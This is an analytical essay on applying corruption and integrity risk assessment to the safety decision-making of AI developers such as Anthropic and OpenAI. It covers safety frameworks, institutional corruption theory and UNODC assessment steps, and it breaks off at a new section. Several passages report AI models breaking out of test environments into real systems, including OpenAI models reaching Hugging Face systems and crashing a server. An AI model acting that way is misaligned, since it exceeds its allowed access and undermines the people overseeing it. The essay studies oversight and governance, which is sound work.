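# Corruption and capture risk assessment applied to the internal governance of AI developers

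## How AI developers make safety decisions and what an integrity assessment examines

A corruption risk assessment is a structured search for the points in an organisation where someone could abuse power for private gain. Assessors do not presume that anyone has done so. Public bodies use the method on their own offices. It is one type of integrity risk assessment, a broader category that also covers undue influence and breaches of duty that are not crimes.

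OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they are companies rather than public bodies. A fairly small number of people inside each one make its safety decisions, which are choices about whether, when and under what safeguards to train a model, test it, let staff use it, release it or withdraw it. We need to know who makes these decisions before we can judge whether we can learn anything about them from a method built for public officials that we can't learn from a technical evaluation of the model.

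### Safety frameworks

Much of what outsiders know about developers' safety decisions comes from safety frameworks, which are published rules about which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what must follow when a model has them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effect. For models that meet this threshold, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on which users get exemptions from those filters, and extra security.

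OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels of model capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards in place while developing it.

These documents change quickly. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, but California and the European Union now have their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets those rules. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework remains the foundation for how it handles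 the most serious risks.

Both companies set out a general division of labour.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assesses | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff, with outside experts where OpenAI chooses to ask them |
| Advises | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, who comment on the draft | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company |
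| Decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject the group's advice |
| Stands above | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints directors. They receive the report after approval | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the decisions |

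Anthropic's column has one exception. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even while it proceeds.

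### From training run to incident

At the start of training there is no finished model to test, so rules about capabilities have little to apply to. Presumably research leaders propose a run and executives commit the money, as with any large project. The closest Anthropic's policy comes to requiring approval for a run is the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development applies once a model reaches the Critical level.

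Developers test models for dangerous capabilities during and after training. They report the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent example. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but outside testers also informed its risk judgments and its decision to launch.

Developers have to use judgment to interpret test results. In one test of whether the model could run a political influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones and because the targets were simulated people. These are respectable reasons, but somebody inside the company had to weigh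 and accept them. OpenAI likewise says that its finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Staff often use a model well before customers do. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability worried Anthropic, the company introduced a 24-hour review of alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended) before wider internal use as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use, and a short review could not easily have revealed it. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a section on review before internal deployment.

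Outsiders learn of this stage late, if at all. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed a "Model 2" more capable than its best released model. OpenAI's newer framework covers internal use only "in some cases". The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread.

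The safety decision the public sees is whether and how to release a model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It instead gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Later models came out in two forms, one with strict safeguards for everyone and one with looser safeguards for vetted users.

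Governments can overrule executives' decisions to release a model. Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded successor to Mythos, in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

They can also hold back more than the rules require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. According to Anthropic, a revision in April had already made explicit that the company could pause whenever it saw fit.

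OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, but leadership makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. The institute also finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could halt a release independently of the executives.

OpenAI keeps an incident response plan for when something goes wrong. It may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge whether the problem counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, response teams investigate, and someone determines whether the law requires a report. OpenAI does not name in its framework who makes these decisions.

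In 2026, after Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic introduced more thorough monitoring, hardened its testing environments and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low in its September system card.

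### What an integrity assessor would look at

Suppose a city's procurement office is buying forty ambulances. An engineer writes the specification, a panel scores the bids, the head of the office signs, and a contract manager can approve changes afterwards. An integrity assessor examines this procedure rather than the quality of the ambulances. The assessor checks whether the engineer could write a specification that only one manufacturer can meet, and whether the panel decides how much price will count before it opens the bids. The assessor also checks whether the contract manager can raise the price by a fifth without a second signature, and whether anyone involved has shares in a bidder or a job offer from one.

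An integrity assessment can identify a problem even if nobody has done anything wrong. If the engineer also sits on the scoring panel, assessors record that as a finding even when the engineer is honest, because the next one may not be. They look for places where a decision could be improperly influenced and leave it to investigators to determine who is dishonest. The full method follows set steps and ends with a table of risks that names a person responsible for treating each one.

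Most of what an integrity assessment examines in procurement applies readily to an AI developer. Wording a capability threshold is like writing a tender specification, and classing a test result as inconclusive is like scoring a bid.

Developers can also change their frameworks after adopting them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for changing the newer framework, and material updates go to the board committee "for oversight". More people may propose changes there than at Anthropic, including a Head of Preparedness. However, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and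 gave its duties to other groups. An assessor would want to know who does that work now, which the published framework does not show.

A case from November 2026 illustrates what an integrity assessment adds to testing the model. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

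That seems right, but the choice of reading has consequences. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the threshold (the trust can also ask for a review). Better measurements of the model would narrow the uncertainty. An integrity assessment examines what those measurements would not show: who drew the conclusion, what that person stood to gain or lose by it, and who was in a position to object. It cannot show whether the model is dangerous, and a company with flawless procedures could still misjudge a model badly.

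Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. His position gives him an interest in how people see those choices, but his critics would be unlikely to dispute this point.

### What AI governance already borrows

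Some of the tools already exist. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025, and sorted nearly all of them into 23 types. One type is conflict-of-interest protection, which they define as managing financial interests and company structure so that leaders can put safety ahead of profit in critical situations. Examples include limits on ownership stakes and protection against shareholder pressure. Another type is whistleblower reporting and protection, which includes anonymous channels and guarantees against retaliation.

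Both are rare in the collection:

| Type of measure | Measures (of 831) | Documents (of 13) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
| Conflict-of-interest protection | 8 | 3 |

I would put more weight on the right-hand column than on the left, because two long government documents, one British and one American, supply 373 of the 831 measures, so the raw counts largely reflect what those two list. Even when counted by document, conflict of interest ranks last of the 23 types. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency does not show importance or adoption, and they did not study whether any of the measures work.

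Individual companies have also adopted some integrity safeguards. Anthropic's policy bars both the organisations and the individuals who review a Risk Report from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal ties to anyone there. The policy's governance section has no equivalent rules for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision under review, though Anthropic may well have such rules elsewhere.

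As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a corruption risk assessment of an AI developer, so applying the method to one is still a proposal. The AI Safety Index, one of the closest existing exercises, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Its July edition gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. These grades allow comparison between companies, but they do not show who could have improperly influenced a particular decision at each step. Anthropic commits to a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. An integrity assessor would also ask whether someone could follow those procedures exactly and still get the result they wanted.

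The concept of corruption is hard to apply to AI developers' safety decisions. An official who steers a contract to a friend abuses the office, but an executive who releases a model early to beat a rival may be doing just what the shareholders want. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a rushed release could betray either company's declared purpose. It is far from clear whether that is enough to call such a release corrupt.

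## Whether a bad safety decision can be called corruption

Most anti-corruption groups define corruption as "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". *Defining corruption in context* (Dobson Phillips, Dávid-Barrett and Barrington, 2021) turns this into tests to apply in order. Someone must hold entrusted power, abuse it, and gain privately from the abuse. The paper adds harm to the public interest as a further test, largely to settle cases the others leave unclear.

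Corruption does not seem to be limited to public office, although an older version of the definition refers to public office instead of entrusted power, and some scholars still hold that corruption proper happens only in the public sphere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* points out that a gambler who bribes a boxer to lose has corrupted the fight, though neither holds public office. On that account, corruption depends on having a role in an institution, so a chief executive who embezzles company money is also corrupt. Transparency International New Zealand's *What Is Corruption?* includes company executives among those who can take part in corruption, and the Basel Institute on Governance's *What is corruption* covers power that comes from an influential corporate role.

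A company differs from a public office in that shareholders appoint its directors, who in turn appoint executives, largely to make money for the shareholders. Whether an early release betrays anyone therefore depends on whom the executive was supposed to serve.

### Who entrusted the power

Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, so their executives most obviously answer to the shareholders. An executive who releases a model early to raise profits, and hides nothing from the board, has probably not betrayed the shareholders.

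OpenAI's directors have different duties. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general secured matching commitments, according to Delaware News (2025).

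Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that the company must balance that benefit against shareholders' interests, and considers this more important than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The legal wording suggests the opposite for safety decisions, since a duty to balance money against safety is looser than a duty to ignore money. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing leaves it "wiggle room".

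It is harder to argue that the public entrusted developers with anything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the people who would bear those risks did not appoint anyone to act for them. Dobson Phillips and colleagues argue that anyone who forms a company takes on responsibilities to society, though they admit that this is not entrusting in the strictest sense. The political theorist Mark Warren holds that everyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it in proportion to their stake. He meant this for democracies, and applying it literally to a model release would give most of the world a vote. A claim of betrayal is stronger when it rests on a promise the company made.

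### Abuse when no rule forbids it

An abuse of power can be lawful. Until 1977, US companies could legally bribe foreign officials to win contracts, which most people would still call corrupt. Dobson Phillips and colleagues also treat breaches of professional standards as abuses of power, along with conduct that follows the letter of a rule but violates its spirit.

This test is awkward to apply to AI developers because they write many of their own standards. An executive who wants to release a model could propose a looser threshold, get it approved and then comply with it. An assessor could instead ask what the decision-maker's power was for. OpenAI's agreement with California, for example, lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. A director who votes for a release to lift the share price therefore misuses the position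 even if the model meets every threshold.

When a company has made no such commitment, there is less basis for judging whether a bad safety decision was corrupt. But someone whose job is to report test results still owes an honest report to the colleagues who rely on it, even if no policy says so.

### Private gain when everyone holds shares

Dobson Phillips and colleagues define private gain broadly to include money, status and power, whether they go to an individual, a group or an institution. They acknowledge that this definition is hard to apply to companies, whose purpose usually includes private gain.

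Paying staff in shares makes it even harder to tell whether a bad safety decision was corrupt. Suppose a safety lead holds $2 million in shares and a launch raises their value by 5%. The lead gains $100,000 whether the evidence of safety was excellent or fabricated. If nearly every successful release enriches nearly everyone involved, assessors can't use private gain to tell good decisions from bad ones. The shares do create a conflict of interest, which is a reason to check a decision but doesn't prove that it was corrupt. The test for abuse therefore has to come before the test for gain, because a gain counts only if it results from an abuse. At an AI developer, the finding will depend mostly on whether there was an abuse.

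Some cases that people call corruption involve no obvious personal gain. In 2021 an independent panel on the 1987 murder of Daniel Morgan found "a form of institutional corruption" in London's Metropolitan Police. The panel was concerned about dishonesty that protected the force's reputation. Political theorists also use the term "institutional corruption", but what they describe need not involve dishonesty.

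### Institutional corruption in Thompson and Lessig

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, developed the concept in the 1990s, using a US Senate scandal as his main example. Five senators had intervened with a regulator to help Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan businessman who had helped fund their campaigns. Raising campaign money and helping constituents are both part of a senator's job, and at least some of the five did not seem to have the motives of someone who takes a bribe.

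Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, compares institutional with individual corruption on three elements:

| | Individual corruption | Institutional corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | Personal, such as a bribe | Useful mainly for doing the job, such as campaign funds |
| Advantage given in return | A specific action | Access, meaning a better chance to exert influence |
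| Link between them | A corrupt motive | A tendency to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, whatever the motive |

A real case can involve both individual and institutional corruption. Thompson (2013), in *Two Concepts of Corruption*, argues that institutional corruption usually does more damage, and that people overlook it partly because those involved are often respectable officials trying to do their jobs.

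Lawrence Lessig's *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013) describes institutional corruption as an influence that makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve that purpose. The influence may be legal and even ethical by current standards. It must be systemic, which means regular and predictable, and strategic, which means that other people use it to bring about the deviation. Laziness also makes institutions worse, but it doesn't count as institutional corruption. Money is the most common influence, though ideology alone could corrupt a judiciary.

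Corruption in Lessig's sense is not always bad. The Washington Post "corrupted" the Nixon presidency by weakening it, and Lessig thinks the newspaper was right to do so. His definition applies only to institutions that have a purpose, but it does not specify what that purpose must be.

Thompson prefers to focus on procedures, because an institution can have several purposes and people who disagree about them need a legitimate procedure to settle the disagreement. The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks both accounts let individuals off too easily. For damage to count as corruption, Miller's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, requires that someone intended, foresaw or should have foreseen it, or that someone whom it corrupted could have avoided it. Otherwise the damage is only "corrosion". Miller's example is a court system that declines over decades of shrinking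 budgets without anyone being able to notice or prevent it. Thompson objects that institutional corruption is so hard to eliminate because people can take part in it openly and with good intentions, and that Miller's approach obscures this.

### Whether the concept fits AI developers

The argument that AI developers are vulnerable to institutional corruption has three premises:

- The company has a stated purpose beyond profit.
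- An influence works on the company systematically.
- The influence diverts the company from its purpose.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a stated purpose, but one might object that "the long term benefit of humanity" is too vague for anyone to tell when they have departed from it. Executives could cite it for releasing a model that helps medical research and for withholding the same model because it helps attackers. One reply, based on Thompson's focus on procedure, is that people who disagree about what benefits humanity can still agree that a manager should not edit a risk report to get a particular answer.

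One objection is that a public benefit corporation may also pursue profit, so pursuing it can't by itself be a diversion. This objection is weak for OpenAI's decisions about safety and security, in which directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company has not publicly explained how it interprets the scope of "safety and security". The objection is stronger for Anthropic, because its directors are supposed to weigh profit.

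The need for capital is the obvious candidate for the influence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Capital resembles campaign money in that a developer can't pursue its mission at the frontier without it. This matters for reform because, although reformers can simply ban bribes, Thompson argues that if they restrict an institutional gain, they must find another way to supply it.

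Lessig's word "strategic" makes his definition hard to apply here. Most investors presumably want a return and don't particularly want unsafe releases. Some have more direct influence, since a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end its trust arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). An investor who threatened to use that power to speed up a release would clearly be exerting strategic influence, but the power's existence doesn't show that anyone has done this. Thompson's definition doesn't require a strategy, but it does require that someone, typically an outsider, receives an advantage, so a critic would have to say who gets special access to a developer's decisions and how.

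The hardest claim to establish is that money actually diverts developers from their purposes. In one incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, then disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Because of these events, the critics question whether OpenAI considered only its mission.

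The events raise the question of corruption, but the same timeline could result from commercial haste, negligence or an honest misjudgment. OpenAI said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation, and in August the company announced new safeguards and slower training. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has testified that it had twice formally requested model delays and met no pushback.

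Thompson and Lessig would point out that showing a corrupting tendency does not require proving a bad motive in any one case. It does require evidence about many decisions, however, and outsiders know the details of only a few. The need for capital plausibly diverts AI developers from their purposes, but the public evidence does not establish that it does.

### Four invented cases

If a safety lead who owns shares approves a release on good evidence, the approval is not corrupt, even though the lead profits. If the model later causes harm that the evidence gave no reason to expect, the approval was an honest error. But Thompson holds that once an institution has legitimately adopted conflict-of-interest rules, violating them is itself corrupt. If the company barred shareholders from this role and the lead concealed the shares, the approval would be corrupt even if the evidence was good.

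**The same lead suppresses a test result.** Suppose the model gave useful help toward a biological weapon in 9 of 40 trials, and the lead deletes this from the report so that the launch can go ahead. This is ordinary corruption because the lead abused entrusted power for private gain. It is still ordinary corruption if the lead mainly wanted to protect the team's reputation, since private gain includes gains to a group. Losing the result through carelessness would be negligence. If the lead left it out of the summary because the test was faulty, and recorded the reason where reviewers would see it, that would be a judgment call, though perhaps a mistaken one. If the company routinely promotes people whose reports cause no delays, the case may also involve institutional corruption.

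A chief executive who releases a model early, sincerely believing that a rival would do worse, is not individually corrupt if they have the authority to decide, tell the board the real reasons and skip no required check. The decision is an honest error if the belief is reasonable but false, and negligence if the executive never tried to verify it. Such beliefs are relevant under OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does.

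The verdict changes if the executive misleads the board or bypasses a required review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such conduct noble cause corruption, as when police fabricate evidence against someone they believe is guilty. The conduct can be corrupt even if the executive is sincere, and a company with sincere leaders can still be institutionally corrupt if the need to please investors tends to make them skip checks. The belief itself is also suspect, because leaders at every developer can hold it at once and they can't all be right.

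A company with no safety mission that releases a dangerous model to make money may be acting recklessly or illegally. But if profit is its only purpose, pursuing profit does not divert the company from its purpose in Lessig's sense. A safety team that kept delaying profitable launches would be a better candidate for the corrupting influence. The answer could be different under Miller's theory, in which institutions exist to serve some human good, whatever their owners say. An employee of this company who hid test results that management had asked for could still be corrupt.

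A company can escape the charge of corruption by promising nothing. This may seem perverse, but escaping the charge does not excuse what the company did. The encyclopedia gives genocide as an example of a wrong that is not corruption.

### The competition objection

Competition may be the main cause of bad safety decisions. A developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers, staff and investment to one that doesn't. Every developer might prefer a slower pace, but none can impose it alone. If we replaced every executive with a scrupulous one, the pressure would remain and many of the decisions might be the same. On this view nobody is corrupt, and calling these decisions corruption blames individuals for a structural fault. It also suggests the wrong remedy, which is better ethics at one company rather than an agreement or a law covering every developer.

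Some evidence supports this view. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as making clear that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. Thompson's theory also supports part of the objection. Thompson agrees with critics that when a company pollutes and passes the savings on to consumers, this is better described as market failure than as institutional corruption, and says that the revised theory excludes such cases. A pure race between developers, in which each follows its own procedures and deceives nobody, looks much more like pollution than like the Keating case.

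Competition and corruption often occur together. When every firm bidding for government contracts pays bribes, an honest firm loses. Competition explains the bribes, but they are still bribes. Thompson makes a similar point about fundraising, where a politician who refuses to give big donors special access is less likely to win reelection. An AI developer's staff could face the same pressure and respond by openly shortening a test or by hiding its result, but only hiding the result would be clearly corrupt.

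Competition also leaves a leading developer some choice about when to release models. About a month after the filing, for example, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Pausing releases does not necessarily mean pausing training, and a company in a weaker position might not have been able to do the same.

Thompson noticed that both sides in an ethics case have a reason to misdescribe it. According to the summary in City Ethics' *Ethics in Congress IV*, accusers blame the individual and ignore everyone else who behaves similarly, while defenders blame the institution to excuse the individual. An executive who blames a bad safety decision on the race between AI developers may be right, but a guilty executive would also say this.

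A corruption risk assessment does not need to accuse anyone, which answers the complaint about accusing individuals. Terracol (2015) notes in *Corruption risk assessment and management approaches in the public sector* that the Council of Europe even recommends that assessors focus on practices that compromise an institution's ability to do its job impartially, rather than on corruption directly.

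This reply addresses the accusation but not the claim about causes. If competition is the main problem, a developer could respond to an assessment by fixing every weakness in its procedures and still be under pressure to rush. Many of the people being assessed will also hear "corruption" as an accusation, whatever the assessor intends. It would be sensible to reserve the word for conduct like suppressing the test result and to call the rest integrity risks.

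Assessments of several developers could help show how much competition matters. If assessors found the same weakness in all of them, such as managers who set launch dates before testing is finished, a shared cause would be more likely than individual failings. Thompson argues that reform has to reach more than one institution, because leaders need to believe that others will join them.

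## How a corruption risk assessment is carried out

*State of Integrity* (2020) is a guide to corruption risk assessment from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), written for public bodies with little money or staff to spare. It recommends that a working group of the organisation's own employees carry out the assessment, with outside advisers where the group lacks expertise.

Management appoints the group and tells everyone else that the group is not running an investigation. Staff may still resist because they expect a hunt for scapegoats, and managers may suspect a plot to replace them. According to UNODC, the work takes at least several brainstorming sessions, followed by two to three months of collecting and checking information. Leaders should back the work openly but not say what they think the main risks are, because the group might then look only for those. If members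 come across actual wrongdoing, UNODC suggests they refer it to management. At an AI developer, where management makes the decisions being assessed, it would be safer to refer it to a board committee.

### The seven steps

The group first examines the organisation's operating environment. It asks which laws govern the organisation, who oversees it, how those overseers react to reports of corruption, and whether people follow the formal rules or informal ones. The group records its findings in a short memo so that all its members start from the same information.

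In step two the group identifies risks. UNODC advises members to "think like a thief". In the ambulance purchase described earlier, a thief might get the engineer to require a door width that only one manufacturer offers. The group produces a list of such schemes that is short enough to rank. Groups often leave off schemes that a rule already forbids, even though most corruption involves breaking existing rules. Junior members may also defer to senior ones, so UNODC suggests splitting the group by seniority or collecting opinions anonymously.

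UNODC wants the list of corruption risks confined to offences under the UN's anti-corruption convention or national law. In its experience, groups that use "corruption" loosely end up with plans containing few concrete actions. At an AI developer, however, this limit would exclude many of the influences on safety decisions, because they are legal. An assessor could include them and still be specific by naming particular acts, such as deleting a test result or skipping a required review.

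The third step is to prioritise the risks. The group interviews staff and reads complaints, audit reports and past cases. It also checks how often managers override existing controls. If managers regularly waive a second signature, either the control has failed or it gets in the way of the work. The group then rates each risk's likelihood and harm as low, medium or high and places it on a three-by-three grid. In UNODC's example, a forestry agency rates bribes to allow illegal logging as high on both scales, which makes them a major risk. Small payments from farmers who want to graze cattle in the reserve are low on both, so they are a minor risk.

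There is no objective way to calculate either rating. People overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily recall, so a bribery scandal in the news leads them to rank bribery higher, even though officials hiding a stake in a bidder may be more common. UNODC recommends warning members about this bias and requiring them to give reasons for their ratings.

In step four, the group writes the mitigation plan. For each priority risk, it works out why existing controls fall short and what would strengthen them. The plan lists actions, resources and deadlines, and names a person responsible for each action. It also needs indicators to show whether each measure worked. Sometimes a group finds that there are too many controls. One government organisation was protecting its office equipment with weekly inventories, guards at every exit and cameras monitoring the guards, and decided it could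 do without some of the auditors.

The organisation carries out the plan in step five, after senior management has approved it and built it into ordinary budgets and work plans. UNODC recommends publishing the plan, except for details that would help people avoid detection. In step six, the organisation uses the indicators to evaluate the measures and makes recommendations. In step seven, it adjusts its procedures, staffing and resources, and the cycle starts again. The guide covers the last three steps much more briefly than the first four.

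### Klitgaard's formula

A well-known formula can help with step two. In 1988 the economist Robert Klitgaard proposed that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability:

C = M + D − A

An official is in a good position to demand a bribe if nobody else can grant a permit, the official can decide whether to grant it, and nobody checks the decision. A developer's testing team could be in a similar position if it alone has full access to an unreleased model, it decides whether a worrying result counts as inconclusive, and nobody else reads the raw transcripts. An assessor should look closely at such a team.

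The formula works better as a checklist than as an equation. Its terms have no units, and nothing justifies adding them rather than multiplying them. Taken literally, it implies that a monopoly produces corruption even without discretion, yet a clerk who must issue a permit to every applicant on the same day has little to offer in return for a bribe.

Another criticism is that the formula leaves out collective behaviour. Drawing on interviews in Kenya and Uganda, the political scientists Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell argued in 2013 that many reforms fail because they are designed as if somebody in charge wants honest conduct and will enforce it. Where people expect everyone else to take bribes, one person's refusal changes little, and those who should punish bribery may be taking bribes too. Something similar could happen at a company where every team softens its test reports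 before a launch because the other teams do. Reducing one team's discretion would not change what its members expect other teams to do.

### Inherent risk, residual risk and the register

Inherent risk is the risk an organisation would face if it had no controls. Residual risk is what remains with its existing controls in place. UNODC gives the example of a supplier that delivers substandard goods. The contract penalises this, but the penalty is useless if the employee who receives the goods doesn't notice the defect or takes a bribe to ignore it. A second inspector who knows the product would reduce this residual risk.

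Assessors record all this in a risk register. Two invented entries for the ambulance purchase might look like this:

| Risk | Inherent likelihood and impact | Existing control | Residual likelihood and impact | Action and person responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer writes a specification that only one manufacturer can meet | High, high | Head of the office reads the specification | Medium, high | A second engineer reviews it. Chief engineer, by 31 March |
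| Contract manager raises the price for a favoured supplier | High, medium | Finance must sign any rise above 20% | Medium, medium | Lower the limit to 5%. Finance director, by 30 April |

The first control is weak because the head of the office may not know enough about ambulances to spot a rigged specification. Assessors should record both inherent and residual risk, since the difference shows how much the organisation relies on its controls. If the head of the office stops reading specifications, the first risk returns to its inherent level, which a register listing only residual risk would not show.

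### Why multiplying scores can mislead

UNODC prefers to rate risks in words because numbers can make people overconfident in their estimates. Many organisations still rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two and deal with the highest-scoring risks first.

Suppose an AI developer's risk register contains two risks. The first is that staff may accept expensive dinners from a firm that sells testing services, and the company rates this risk 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact. The second is that someone may hide a result showing that a model gives real help toward a biological weapon, and the company rates this risk 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 8 for the dinners and 5 for the hidden result, so the company deals with the dinners first.

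The ratings rank risks but don't measure their size. Suppose the dinners have a 50% chance each year of causing a bad purchase that wastes $100,000, for an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If the hidden result has a 1% chance each year of leading to $1 billion of harm, its expected loss is $10 million a year, or 200 times as much. The catastrophe is 10,000 times as harmful as the bad purchase, but the scale makes it look only two and a half times as harmful.

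Official guides also underrate rare, severe risks. *A Practical Guide for Corruption Risk Assessment and Management*, from Kenya's Ethics and Anti-Corruption Commission (EACC), scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A risk with low likelihood and high impact scores 1 × 3 = 3, which is lower than the 2 × 2 = 4 for a risk that is moderate on both. UNODC's grid uses words instead of numbers and avoids this reversal, but it rates a rare, severe risk as "moderate", the same as a frequent, minor one.

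This matters more for AI developers than for most public offices because developers' safety frameworks mostly address rare and catastrophic harm. Likelihood is also particularly hard to rate. UNODC suggests asking whether similar corruption has happened before, but hardly anyone outside a developer would know whether its staff had ever hidden a dangerous test result. An assessor who is reassured by the lack of known cases will rate the likelihood as 1.

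Impact ratings can also be too low because they leave out harm to outsiders. UNODC's guide mostly counts harm to the organisation's money, reputation and ability to carry out its mandate. If a food inspector takes a small bribe and an infected product causes an outbreak, the agency may lose almost no money, but it has failed to protect public health, which is its mandate. A company whose only aim is profit has no such mandate, so it could rate a disaster by what the disaster costs its shareholders. An assessment of an AI developer should therefore count harm to outsiders explicitly.

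The simplest fix is for the company to send every risk with an impact of 5 to the board, whatever its likelihood. This seems the best option for AI developers because it doesn't depend on likelihood, which nobody can estimate well. But a manager who wants to avoid the board could rate the impact as 4, so the company would have to define a 5 in advance and have someone else apply the definition.

Another fix is to widen the impact scale so that the five levels count as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The dinners then score 4 × 10 = 40 and the hidden result scores 1 × 10,000 = 10,000. A company could also stop multiplying and show the board the likelihood and impact ratings side by side, since directors learn more from "rare and catastrophic" than from "5".

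None of these repairs determines how much to spend on controls. UNODC says a control should not cost more than the damage it would prevent, but that rule permits almost any expense when the damage could be enormous.

### Who carries out the assessment

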